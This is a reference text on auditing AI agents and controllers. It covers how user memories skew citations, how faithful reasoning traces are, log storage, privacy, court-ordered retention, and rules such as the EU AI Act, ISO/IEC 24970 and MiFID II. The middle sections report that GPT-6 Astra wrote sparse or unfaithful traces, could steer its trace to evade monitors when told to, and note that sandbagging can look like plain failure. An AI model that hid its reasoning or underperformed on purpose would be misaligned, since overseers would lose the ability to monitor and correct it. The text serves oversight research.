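Hagar used the framework to test whether an agent's memory of its user affects the sources it cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one with a false claim or conspiracy theory. The agent had either no memory or one of nine short ones, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Hagar ran every combination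 ten times, for 3,000 runs in total.

| Memory | Change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| User likes a particular publisher | That publisher appears among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often |
| User is a Republican | First three citations shift to the right, as if one left-leaning source became right-leaning in about every fifth answer |
| User is a Democrat | Small shift to the left, not statistically significant |
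| User distrusts mainstream media and suspects problems with the election | Similar shift to the right; the false or conspiratorial article appears 6.3 points more often |
| User keeps a houseplant | No detectable change on average |

The effect of naming a publisher is the most convincing because it appeared in all six models. The increase in dubious citations came mainly from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited the article in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models made no dubious citations. The count also includes answers that cited the article to criticise it.

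Results for single models need careful interpretation, because the houseplant memory affected some of them. It moved Opus 5.5's citations to the right by 0.133 on Hagar's scale, close to the 0.173 for media distrust. The houseplant result was not corrected for multiple tests and may be chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about attributing one model's shift to the content of one memory.

Hagar acknowledges that commercial products use other harnesses and accumulate much longer memories, so the size of the effects may differ there. The consequence for logging does not depend on their size. In these runs, the memory reached the model in a message that the user would not see. An auditor with a log of only the question, the searches and the answer would see an agent that preferred certain newspapers for no apparent reason. Logging the full input would reveal the memory, but only repeated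 runs with and without it could show that it mattered.

### How often reasoning traces disclose an influence

A reasoning trace appears to explain directly why an action was chosen. Researchers call a trace faithful if it mentions the factors that affected the result. They usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers answer C. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, a faithful trace should mention the hint.

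Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, the traces acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion in 53.9% of cases and hints that appealed to consistency in 35.5%.

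These percentages are less exact than they look. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three different methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between studies mean little. Some answers may also have changed by chance rather than because of the hint, since hosted models' outputs vary even at temperature zero. Answering a multiple-choice question is also very different from deciding on a refund. A model can often answer the question without writing anything down, whereas a long task may require it to write out more of its reasoning.

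A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, because a trace can mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced the answer. Still, the gap is large, and an operator who logs only the final answer loses most of these mentions.

A trace is therefore better evidence of what it mentions than of what it leaves out. The line "The total is €64, below the limit" supports the explanation that the agent looked at the order's total instead of the damaged item. If the customer had also threatened to post a bad review and the trace omitted it, the omission would not show that the threat had no effect. To find out, the auditor would have to remove the threat and run the agent again.

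### Summaries, encryption and unwritten reasoning

An operator who runs an open-weight model can log its whole reasoning trace. An operator who uses a commercial provider's model can log only the reasoning that the provider returns. Some providers return a summary, or an encrypted block that the operator can store and send back to the model but cannot read. A summary interprets the reasoning and can omit the one sentence that matters. An encrypted block is useful to an auditor only if the provider agrees to decrypt it.

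Some of a model's reasoning is never written out as text, and no log format can recover it. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

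### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well an observer, here another AI model, can work out what a model is doing from its record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the details and compares monitors that read only the reasoning trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

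Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its reasoning, and generally from the full record too, but easier to monitor from its actions. It was harder mostly because it wrote shorter reasoning traces and more often left them nearly or completely empty. When the traces were equally long, the difference largely disappeared in several tests but remained in others. In one set of health questions, for example, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave reasons that appeared independent of that opinion.

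Astra also has more control over what it writes in its trace. Researchers gave the models instructions for writing the trace, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. OpenAI is investigating the cause and is fairly confident that the new architecture is not responsible.

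OpenAI stresses that the evidence of Astra's ability to evade monitors comes mostly from tests that instructed it to do so, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. These findings are somewhat reassuring about deliberate deception, but the shorter and emptier traces appeared without instructions to evade. An auditor reviewing an ordinary refund would therefore have less to read, even if the agent wasn't trying to conceal anything.

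### Why operators should log the traces anyway

The same tests provide the best argument for keeping reasoning traces, because monitors that could read the reasoning performed substantially better than those that saw only actions. OpenAI expects action-only monitors to catch many highly destructive acts, but not subtler misconduct. If an agent does badly on a safety test, its actions may look the same whether it tried and failed or deliberately underperformed. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also needed the traces to judge what the agents were trying to achieve.

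A discarded trace is also hard to replace. The operator can run the agent again, but the new trace is evidence about the new run, and a hosted model may well write different reasoning the second time even if it issues the same refund.

The record should show whether the reasoning trace is the full text, a summary, an encrypted block or missing, and include the number of reasoning tokens if the provider reports it. If the entry for the €64 refund has a single line of reasoning, the auditor can then tell whether the model wrote only that line or somebody shortened a longer trace.

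## Storage, privacy and trade secrets as limits on logging

Auditors benefit from full records that include the complete input at every step and the reasoning trace, with a second copy held by an outside party. Operators have reasons to keep less, including the cost of storage, data-protection law and the need to keep their methods secret.

### How much space the records take

Consider a robot controller that acts 50 times a second all year. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the log contains

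50 × 31,536,000 = 1,576,800,000 steps

or nearly 29 times as many as the whole public Minari collection. Suppose that each record has 64 numbers of 4 bytes, or 256 bytes in all, and that a camera adds a small colour image of 640 × 480 pixels at 3 bytes per pixel.

| Log | Calculation | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling controller, one step every five minutes | 105,120 steps × 256 bytes | 27 MB |
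| Robot, numbers only | 1.577 billion steps × 256 bytes | 404 GB |
| Robot's images, uncompressed | 1.577 billion × 921,600 bytes | 1,453 TB |
| Robot's images, each compressed to 50 KB | 1.577 billion × 50,000 bytes | 79 TB |
| Robot's images as video at 2 megabits a second | 31.5 million seconds × 250,000 bytes | 7.9 TB |

The numbers fit on one ordinary disk, while the raw images need 3,600 times as much space. Compressed video takes up a manageable amount of space but loses detail. An auditor who re-runs the policy on a decompressed image is therefore giving it a different input from the original, so a different action no longer suggests that the log is false.

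Agent logs are mostly text and take up far less space, unless the software stores the same text repeatedly. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, each of which adds 4,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results. At about 4 bytes per token, these 4 million tokens occupy 16 MB. At each step, however, the harness sends the model the earlier text again, up to the most it can read at once, here 200,000 tokens. A log that stores this whole context at every step grows quickly for 50 steps and then adds 200,000 tokens each time:

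4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) + 950 × 200,000 = 195,100,000 tokens

That is about 780 MB, or 49 times as much.

Text is still cheap to store. Without the repetition, 1,200 such runs, about as many as the transcripts from the July attack on Hugging Face, would take up 19 GB. Having AI models read those transcripts cost about $300 each. *Soei* (2026) reports that a prototype ledger for programming agents reduced the record of one developer's agent activity over five months from 76.1 MB of raw transcripts to 15.2 MB. The ledger holds 42,398 events at an average of about 360 bytes each, which leaves little room for long tool results.

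*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes storing, indexing and retrieving trajectories in enough detail for debugging as a research problem. A copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI suggests that, for text, retrieval is harder than storage. The publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, so they asked for users' conversations. According to The Decoder, OpenAI estimated that it would need about 12 weeks to prepare 20 million conversations and 36 weeks for 120 million, because it had to fetch them from an offline archive. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified conversations that it could search (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

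### Sampling, references and changes

An operator can save space by keeping logs for only a random sample of runs. If a shop keeps 1% of runs and its agent issued 20 wrong refunds in June, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that the sample contains none of them. A random sample is good for estimating how often common events happen but poor for finding a particular event.

The shop could instead keep every failed run and 1% of the others. If 200 of 10,000 runs failed, the log would contain those 200 and 98 others, so the failure rate would appear to be 67% when it is really 2%. An auditor can correct for this if each record includes the probability that the shop would keep it, much as researchers use action probabilities to correct a controller's log. But the €64 refund for one broken lamp did not look like a failure, so the shop would probably have discarded the record of that run.

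Storing content by reference removes the repetition from an agent's log. The software saves each piece of text once and lists, for every step, which pieces the model received. If each step in the long run above adds one piece and a reference takes 32 bytes, the references take about 1.6 MB in total, and the whole log takes less than 18 MB instead of 780 MB. An auditor can still rebuild the exact input of any step, but losing one piece makes the record of up to 50 steps incomplete. Each reference should also include a fingerprint of the text so that the auditor can detect changes to it.

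Controllers' logs can leave out readings that have barely changed. For example, the software might record the outdoor temperature only when it has moved by more than 1 °C since the last entry. The invented cooling policy changes the fan speed by 2 percentage points for each degree, so an auditor who re-runs it from this log may get a speed up to 2 points off. A long gap is also ambiguous, because a steady temperature and a dead sensor leave the same log. Regular full records limit these problems, but even with one every hour, a single lost entry can affect up to 180,000 steps of a controller that acts 50 times a second.

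### Personal data and the GDPR

The refund agent's log contains customers' names, addresses, purchases and complaints. Tool results often contain more than the task requires. A search for one order may return a customer's whole history, and an agent with access to a mailbox can read messages from people who have never dealt with the shop. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agent is nearly equivalent to information about the person. It is also easier to collect, because one deployer handles all of it. They warn that governments or deployers could use it for surveillance. Shi and DiFranzo add that detailed logs can expose workers' actions to developers and auditors who don't need to see them.

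For a shop in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs such a log. Its minimisation rule restricts personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and a related rule limits how long an operator may keep data that identifies people. These rules do not forbid audit logs, but they make it difficult to justify keeping everything in case an auditor asks for it. If the shop keeps refund records to investigate complaints, it needs the order, the amount and the customer's message, but probably not the customer's purchases from five years ago.

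The GDPR also lets people ask an operator to erase their data. The operator can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or to meet a legal duty, such as the minimum retention periods in the EU's AI Act, which apply unless data-protection law provides otherwise. If no exception applies, the operator may have to erase the evidence of a wrong refund at the customer's request before anybody has investigated it.

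Ezell and colleagues propose in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that operators keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if none has occurred yet. This fits the GDPR better than keeping all logs for the same long period, because the operator can justify the extra time by the risk of the particular activity.

### Retention contracts and a court order

Providers' contracts also determine which records exist. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes the company's terms as of June 2025. OpenAI removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days and business customers' API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, unless it was legally required to keep them. It never logged inputs or outputs for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI's lawyers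 referred to the 30-day period again at a hearing in May 2026.

A service can keep logs for a time even under a no-logging option. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found that Google's option kept them for 72 hours.

Under a zero-retention contract, the model provider keeps no copy of what the customer sends. This protects the customer's secrets, but the customer's own log may then be the only record of what the model received, with no second copy to check it against. Dai and colleagues could check their ledger against the provider's copies only because the provider had kept them.

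A court may need records that a provider has promised to delete. In the copyright case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on 13 May 2025 to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. The order did not affect zero-retention data, because there was nothing to preserve.

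The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The order does not explain this exception, but the GDPR or similar law applies in all of these places. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts connected with websites the publishers had listed. An auditor could usually manage with a similarly narrow arrangement that keeps records connected with a dispute and allows normal deletion of other records.

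The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the May order and therefore had to replace over a million conversations in an agreed sample. Moreno (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denies violating the order. Any operator with a deletion schedule needs a tested way to suspend it for particular records, since a complaint about a refund can easily arrive the day after a 30-day retention period ends.

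### Trade secrets and passwords

Logs also contain the company's own secrets. The refund agent's instructions include the rule that a manager must approve refunds above €100, and a dishonest customer who knew this could claim €99. Rivals can train a model to imitate reasoning traces, which gives providers a commercial reason to return only summaries or encrypted text. A controller's log pairs observations with actions, so a competitor with enough of it could train an imitation of the policy without obtaining the weights.

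An auditor has trouble testing an operator's claim that a passage is secret, since only the operator has read it. The two sides could let an independent person, bound to confidentiality, read the passage and decide whether the operator may withhold it.

Passwords and access tokens (strings that let a program use an account) are a more immediate danger. *Soei* reports that 1,326 raw records, from 16 of the developer's 45 agent sessions, contained strings that looked like credentials. Of these, 208 were high-confidence matches for five tokens. People had typed only 44 of the records. The rest were messages and tool arguments from the agents, which repeated secrets they had received and put them into commands. These figures come from one developer's work, and some of the less certain matches may be harmless, but anyone who stole such a log could probably get into the accounts.

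### Redaction, hashing and destroyable keys

Redaction, which removes or masks parts of a record, works best on text with a predictable form. The *Soei* ledger contained no credential-like strings because its software removed them before saving anything, although the software could have missed a password that looks like an ordinary word. An auditor loses little from this kind of redaction, because a label such as "token 3" is enough to show which credential an agent used.

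Ordinary language is harder to redact. A tool that removes names may leave "the only pharmacist in our village", and one that removes every number would also delete the €32 and the €64. Nobody can correct such a mistake later if the software redacts the record before storing it, but if it redacts only the released copy, the operator still holds the sensitive original. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists another option, recording where information came from only in summary form. In the refund case, such a summary might show that the agent had read the customer's message but not that the message mentioned only one broken lamp.

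**Hashing.** An operator can also replace a value with its hash. Nobody can calculate the value from the hash, but anyone can guess values and hash each guess. Agent Audit Trail stores a hash of a tool's arguments. Suppose that the arguments of a refund are a four-digit order number and an amount below €100. There are 10,000 possible order numbers and 10,000 possible amounts in cents, which makes

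10,000 × 10,000 = 100,000,000 combinations

A computer that tries ten million possibilities a second will find the right one within ten seconds. Phone numbers and dates of birth are vulnerable in the same way.

To prevent this, the software can add a long random number, called a salt, to each value before hashing it. A 128-bit salt has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. The operator has to store the salts separately from the hashes, because a thief who gets both can go back to guessing the amount. The auditor needs both the original value and its salt to check a hash, so if the operator loses the salts, the auditor can no longer check the hashes.

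The shop can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy that key when the customer asks for erasure. The encrypted text stays in place, so the hash chain still passes every check, and any backup copies of the encrypted text become unreadable too. This fails if somebody kept a copy of the key, or if the text also exists unencrypted in a search index or an auditor's files. When a message concerns several people, destroying the key erases the evidence about all of them. A regulator would also have to accept that unreadable text counts as erased.

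A dishonest operator could misuse the method to remove evidence without breaking the hash chain. The shop could destroy the key to the €64 refund's record and falsely claim that someone had requested the erasure. An outsider could guard against this by holding a copy of each erasure request. The shop could also leave the amount, the tool and the agent's version unencrypted, so that the refund can be counted in the totals even without the key.

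*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends encrypting selected fields and limiting access by purpose, because a complete log is a valuable target for attackers. It adds that these methods need further specification where several organisations must combine their logs. For example, if a shop and a payment company replace the same order number with different codes, an auditor cannot match a refund to its receipt.

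### Ways to give an auditor access

| Method | How it protects secrets | What it can cost the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Review on site | Records stay on the operator's machines | Time, and control over the tools |
| Redacted release | The operator removes sensitive passages | Evidence that the redaction removes by mistake |
| Secure query environment | The auditor receives only the results of searches or calculations | Single events, if the results are only totals |
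| Tiers of detail | Identities stay hidden until the auditor needs them | Delay, and some leads that the first tier hides |

#### Review on site

OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data on laptops in a single room in San Francisco, an arrangement that could also be used for logs. The News Plaintiffs complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, software that OpenAI would not install and searches that it shut down. In November 2024 they also lost programs and search results stored on one machine. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI attributes the loss to a change of setup that the Times had requested, and states that the Times only needed to run its searches again. In both accounts, the inspectors' work depended on machines that OpenAI maintained. An auditor should at least be able to keep a protected copy of the searches and results.

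#### Redacted release

On 15 December 2025, OpenAI handed over the sample of 20 million conversations with over 19 billion redactions made with an AI tool. Judge Wang put this at more than a thousand per conversation, called it "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the sample with fewer redactions, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*. OpenAI delivered the new version on 22 January. An auditor can avoid some of this delay by testing the redaction tool on a few hundred records before the operator applies it to millions.

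#### Searches and queries

In October 2025, OpenAI offered to search the 20 million conversations itself and produce only those that involved the publishers' work. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argues that disclosing the full sample was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains why the courts disagreed. Judge Wang held that conversations without copied text could also matter, for instance to OpenAI's defence. She considered users' privacy sufficiently protected by cutting the tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting the parties' use of the data by court order. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, finding no rule that required the least burdensome method.

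Data Privacy and Security Insider also observes that if one side controls the search, the other cannot check whether the results are complete. The investigators of the July attack had this problem with the first transcripts that OpenAI selected for them.

In a better version of this method, the auditor writes the queries and the secure environment limits which results are released. Even totals can reveal personal data. If one query counts all refunds in June and another counts all except Ms Weber's, the difference is the number of refunds she received. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each total. In its simplest form, the noise in a count has an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.5, each count is off by 2 on average. An error of that size hardly affects a count of 700 attacking agents, but it would hide the difference between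 40 logged refunds and 42 receipts.

#### Tiers of detail

Chan and colleagues recommend giving each reader only the records and detail that its legitimate purpose requires. They suggest that an independent adjudicator could approve requests for identifiable records. For the unexplained €120 refund, the auditor might start with the daily totals, then compare refunds by order number without customers' names, and request the full conversation only for the refund that does not match. The auditor would need exact totals, since noise could hide the mismatch. Totals would not reveal the €64 refund, so the auditor would also need to read some randomly chosen conversations in full.

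An auditor may need more records after seeing the first ones, so the operator should keep the rest until the audit is over. The publishers had accepted the 20 million conversations but reserved the right to ask for more. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs predated a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop its models from reproducing protected texts, so they could contain copying that the filter would have blocked.

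## What laws and formal standards require to be recorded

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, but it names specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two technical standards in preparation add detail but still let the company that builds the system choose most of what to record. Regulators of securities trading and road vehicles go much further and prescribe individual fields and their formats.

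### The logging duties in the AI Act

Three articles divide the duties between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while the deployer uses it.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
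| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* is less than a page long. It requires logs that serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose
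- helping the provider monitor how the system performs after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

An outside audit is not one of the three purposes, although Article 21 lets authorities request a provider's logs.

Article 12 does not specify the contents of an entry for most systems. According to aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, the provider has to work these out from its risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. For remote biometric identification, the log has to include at least:

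- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

If police searched two hours of footage from a railway station for a suspect, an auditor could use these fields to examine every false match and find out who accepted it. The auditor could not tell how often the system missed the suspect, because the minimum does not include images without a match. Privacy is a good reason to leave those images out, since keeping them would mean storing the face of everyone who walked past. The reason for leaving the software version and the score that triggered the match off the list is less clear.

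The European Commission's *Article 26* requires logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise. Where another law such as the GDPR also applies, aai-institute advises keeping logs for the longer of the two periods. This advice works for laws that set a minimum period, but the GDPR can require earlier deletion.

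The duty covers only logs under the company's control, and several companies may hold parts of an agent's record. A model provider with a zero-retention contract may have no logs to keep. Flux Point Studios, a technology vendor, also warns that an AI system often remains in use after the contract with the supplier that stores its logs ends. A deployer that relies only on that supplier could then lose the logs.

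### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

The duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts.

The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed these to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision and product assessment.

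Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027, leave it unchanged, and never have to log anything under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agents and controllers change often, so many will lose the exemption, but it is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

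Neither of the main examples in this reference is likely to be high-risk. Annex III does not list ordinary refunds. A cooling controller comes closer, because the annex includes safety components of critical infrastructure. But the European Parliament and Council have narrowed "safety component" to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and they exclude systems that only optimise performance or make a service more efficient. The logging duties would therefore probably not apply to a controller that only saves energy, even in a critical data centre.

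The Omnibus also moved machinery to the part of Annex I where the Act's requirements do not apply directly, so any logging duty for a learned controller in an industrial robot must now come mainly from machinery law.

A new annex assigns codes to types of AI so that authorities can specify which systems a certification body is qualified to assess. Systems that "learn from their environment" have one code, and agentic AI has another, listed among emerging technologies that fit nowhere else. A body qualified to assess controllers may therefore not be qualified to assess agents.

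Another change gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, stronger powers over the systems it supervises itself. It can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, and to retain data and documents, though a retention order can preserve only what the system recorded. It can also appoint outside auditors. A company that refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These powers would have helped the investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face, who depended on what OpenAI agreed to supply.

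### ISO/IEC 24970

ISO and IEC are preparing a standard on AI system logging. It covers the capabilities a logging system needs, the events it should record, and how logs should be stored and accessed. The standard is meant for use alongside a risk-management system.

ISO and IEC do not appear to have published ISO/IEC 24970, their standard on AI system logging, yet. On 5 June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final draft stage, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September. The German version is also listed as a final draft on *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the project page of Germany's standards institute, DIN, although the page uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which might suggest publication.

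*Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), contains much of an earlier draft of the standard. National bodies voted on that draft between November 2025 and February 2026. CEN is adopting the standard in parallel, and the final wording may differ.

#### No file format and no fixed step

The draft allows logs to be structured, partly structured or free-form, and gives screenshots as an example of a free-form entry. A typical entry can contain a time, the source of the entry, a code for the kind of event, the content and a severity level. An annex sets out a fuller information model, but only as an example. The draft also mentions JSON and XML only as examples of machine-readable formats. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association for electrical engineering, likewise concludes that the standard imposes no fixed schema. Files in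 ATIF, Inspect's format or a company's own format could be compatible with the standard.

The draft requires companies to log relevant inputs and outputs as often as is technically feasible and sufficient to manage the risk, which need not be at every step. For a continuous stream of data, this can mean logging at one rate in normal operation and at a higher rate during a cyberattack. A company might decide that logging one cooling step in ten is enough to notice that a plant is overheating. An auditor could not use that log to re-run the policy on the missing steps or to estimate how another policy would have performed over a whole run.

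The draft's section on traceability recommends timestamps and ISO's standard date notation, but it requires timestamps to be only as accurate as the type of event and the system's purpose demand. VDE lists timestamps among the information that logs must capture, so another part of the draft may have a firmer requirement.

The draft also uses "controller" for an authorised person or outside agent that takes control of an AI system, not for the system itself. It defines how a person takes control and hands it back, which would help identify an operator's intervention in a reinforcement-learning log.

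#### Events that trigger an entry

Three groups of events can trigger an entry:

| Group | Examples in the draft |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes |
| Automated monitoring | Signs of bias, inputs outside the system's intended range, gradual changes in the model's performance |
| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators |

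According to VDE, the required information includes error codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalation to a person. These fields would help in investigating the refund run in which the payment service timed out, but would help little with the €64 refund for one broken lamp, because no software failed and nobody intervened. The log might contain the customer's request and its outcome, but the company would choose whether to include the text about the single broken lamp.

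The documentation requirements may be more useful to an auditor than the list of events. The provider has to explain how it decided which events to log, justify the accuracy of its timestamps, specify its data structures, and state what the system does when log memory is full. With that information, an auditor can translate a private format and challenge any choice that left out important evidence.

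### The European draft prEN 18229-1

CEN's draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, connects the general standard, ISO/IEC 24970, to Article 12. The draft went out for comment in May 2026 and applies to AI systems in any sector. It cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a source of requirements, so a company that follows the European standard will also have to follow the relevant parts of the international one.

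Smith describes two layers, in which the international standard supplies the technical basis and the European one matches it to the law. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming that the company meets the corresponding duties. The standard remains voluntary, and a company can show compliance in another way. Agent Audit Trail matches its fields to Article 12, but the Act does not require its format either.

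CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027 and its version of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June. If it keeps to these dates, companies with systems in the first high-risk group will have less than six months to apply the finished standards before the logging duties begin.

#### A narrower meaning of traceability

For Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning from its logs. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for a provider or an authority to verify that the system matched the version put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An auditor will often need more detail, because a system can meet both conditions and still make a wrong decision. For example, the refund agent, if it were subject to the standard, could meet both and still pay €64 instead of €32.

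The draft defines an event as a change, such as a new sensor reading, a drop in accuracy or a different security status. The definition also helps with finding omissions because it counts expected changes that do not happen, such as a payment confirmation that never arrives. But a controller that makes twelve decisions in an hour may produce no events if it reads the same temperature and chooses the same fan speed each time.

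The provider must decide how much traceability its system needs by examining the situations in which the system could cause harm. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until somebody could identify the harm and attribute it. For some systems, that could be much longer than the six months in the Act. The contents page in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the draft also groups the events to log by purpose and has separate rules for each of the main stages of biometric identification.

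#### How a company would choose its events

aai-institute proposes five steps for deciding what to log. This table applies them to an invented agent that ranks job applications, which would be a high-risk use:

| Step | Hiring agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Define the purpose and conditions of use | Rank applications for warehouse jobs |
| Identify situations that could lead to a risk | The agent cannot read a scanned CV and ranks the applicant last |
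| Find conditions that reveal the situation | The software extracts fewer than 50 words from a CV |
| Decide what to log for that risk | File type, number of words, rank, any correction by a recruiter |
| Build the log and report on it | A weekly count for the team in charge |

Suppose the agent also ranks people lower if they have taken time off to care for a child. If nobody anticipated this, the log may contain neither the employment dates nor the text of the CVs, and an auditor could not detect the pattern from it. The European draft requires providers to keep reassessing which events they log, but adding a field later does not recover the data missing from earlier entries.

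There are good reasons to let companies choose what to record. A hiring agent and a lift have few events in common, and recording everything would conflict with the duty to limit personal data. The international draft adds that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That uncertainty also supports a small set of compulsory fields, because an investigator may later need facts that seemed unimportant at the start.

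### Order records in securities trading

In securities trading, where computer programs make many of the decisions, regulators prescribe which fields must be recorded. The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, require exchanges and other trading venues to keep data about every order for five years. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/580 lists the fields, such as the firm that submitted the order, that firm's client, the price, the time and a sequence number.

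Each kind of event also has a fixed code. CAME means the trading firm cancelled an order, and CAMO means the venue cancelled it. The truncation flag in reinforcement-learning formats does not show who caused the truncation.

#### The field that identifies the algorithm

Each order record has one field identifying the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another identifying the person or algorithm that decided how to execute it. If one program chose to buy a share and a second program chose the venue, the two fields contain different identifiers. The firm must give each set of code or trading strategy its own identifier, use it consistently, and never reuse it for another algorithm.

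This would be a useful model for the version field in a decision record, but the rule fits ordinary programs better than learned policies. A firm that retrains a policy overnight could argue that the old code still applies because the program and the general strategy have not changed. The code would then be no more precise than the algorithm name in a Minari file. The field also identifies only the decision-maker, so a regulator that wants to learn how an algorithm works has to use its separate power to request a description of the strategy and its limits.

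Venues have some freedom in how they store the data internally, but they must supply it in the prescribed formats when a regulator asks for it. This lets the regulator combine records from different venues without translating each one.

#### Clock rules

Order records from different firms are comparable only if their clocks agree. The rules that took effect with MiFID II set these limits on the difference from Coordinated Universal Time, the international reference:

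| Activity | Largest permitted clock error |
|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds |
| Most other electronic trading | 1 millisecond |
| Trading by voice | 1 second |

Two clocks can be wrong in opposite directions, so the gap between their timestamps can be off by up to twice the permitted clock error. If two high-frequency firms record orders 150 microseconds apart, the order with the later timestamp may have come first. If the timestamps are 250 microseconds apart and both firms comply, the sequence is certain. The reconstructed times in OpenAI's transcripts had no guaranteed error limit.

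#### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

The US goes further by collecting order records in one central database. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account, partly because the relevant data were spread across many markets and firms. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator to build the central database, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

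CAT tracks an order from the customer through every broker and exchange to its execution or cancellation. Firms report each event by the next morning, and the database links their reports. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose something similar for tasks that pass from agent to agent. Ordinary brokers' clocks may be off by up to 50 milliseconds, so if events at two brokers have recorded times less than 100 milliseconds apart, either could have happened first.

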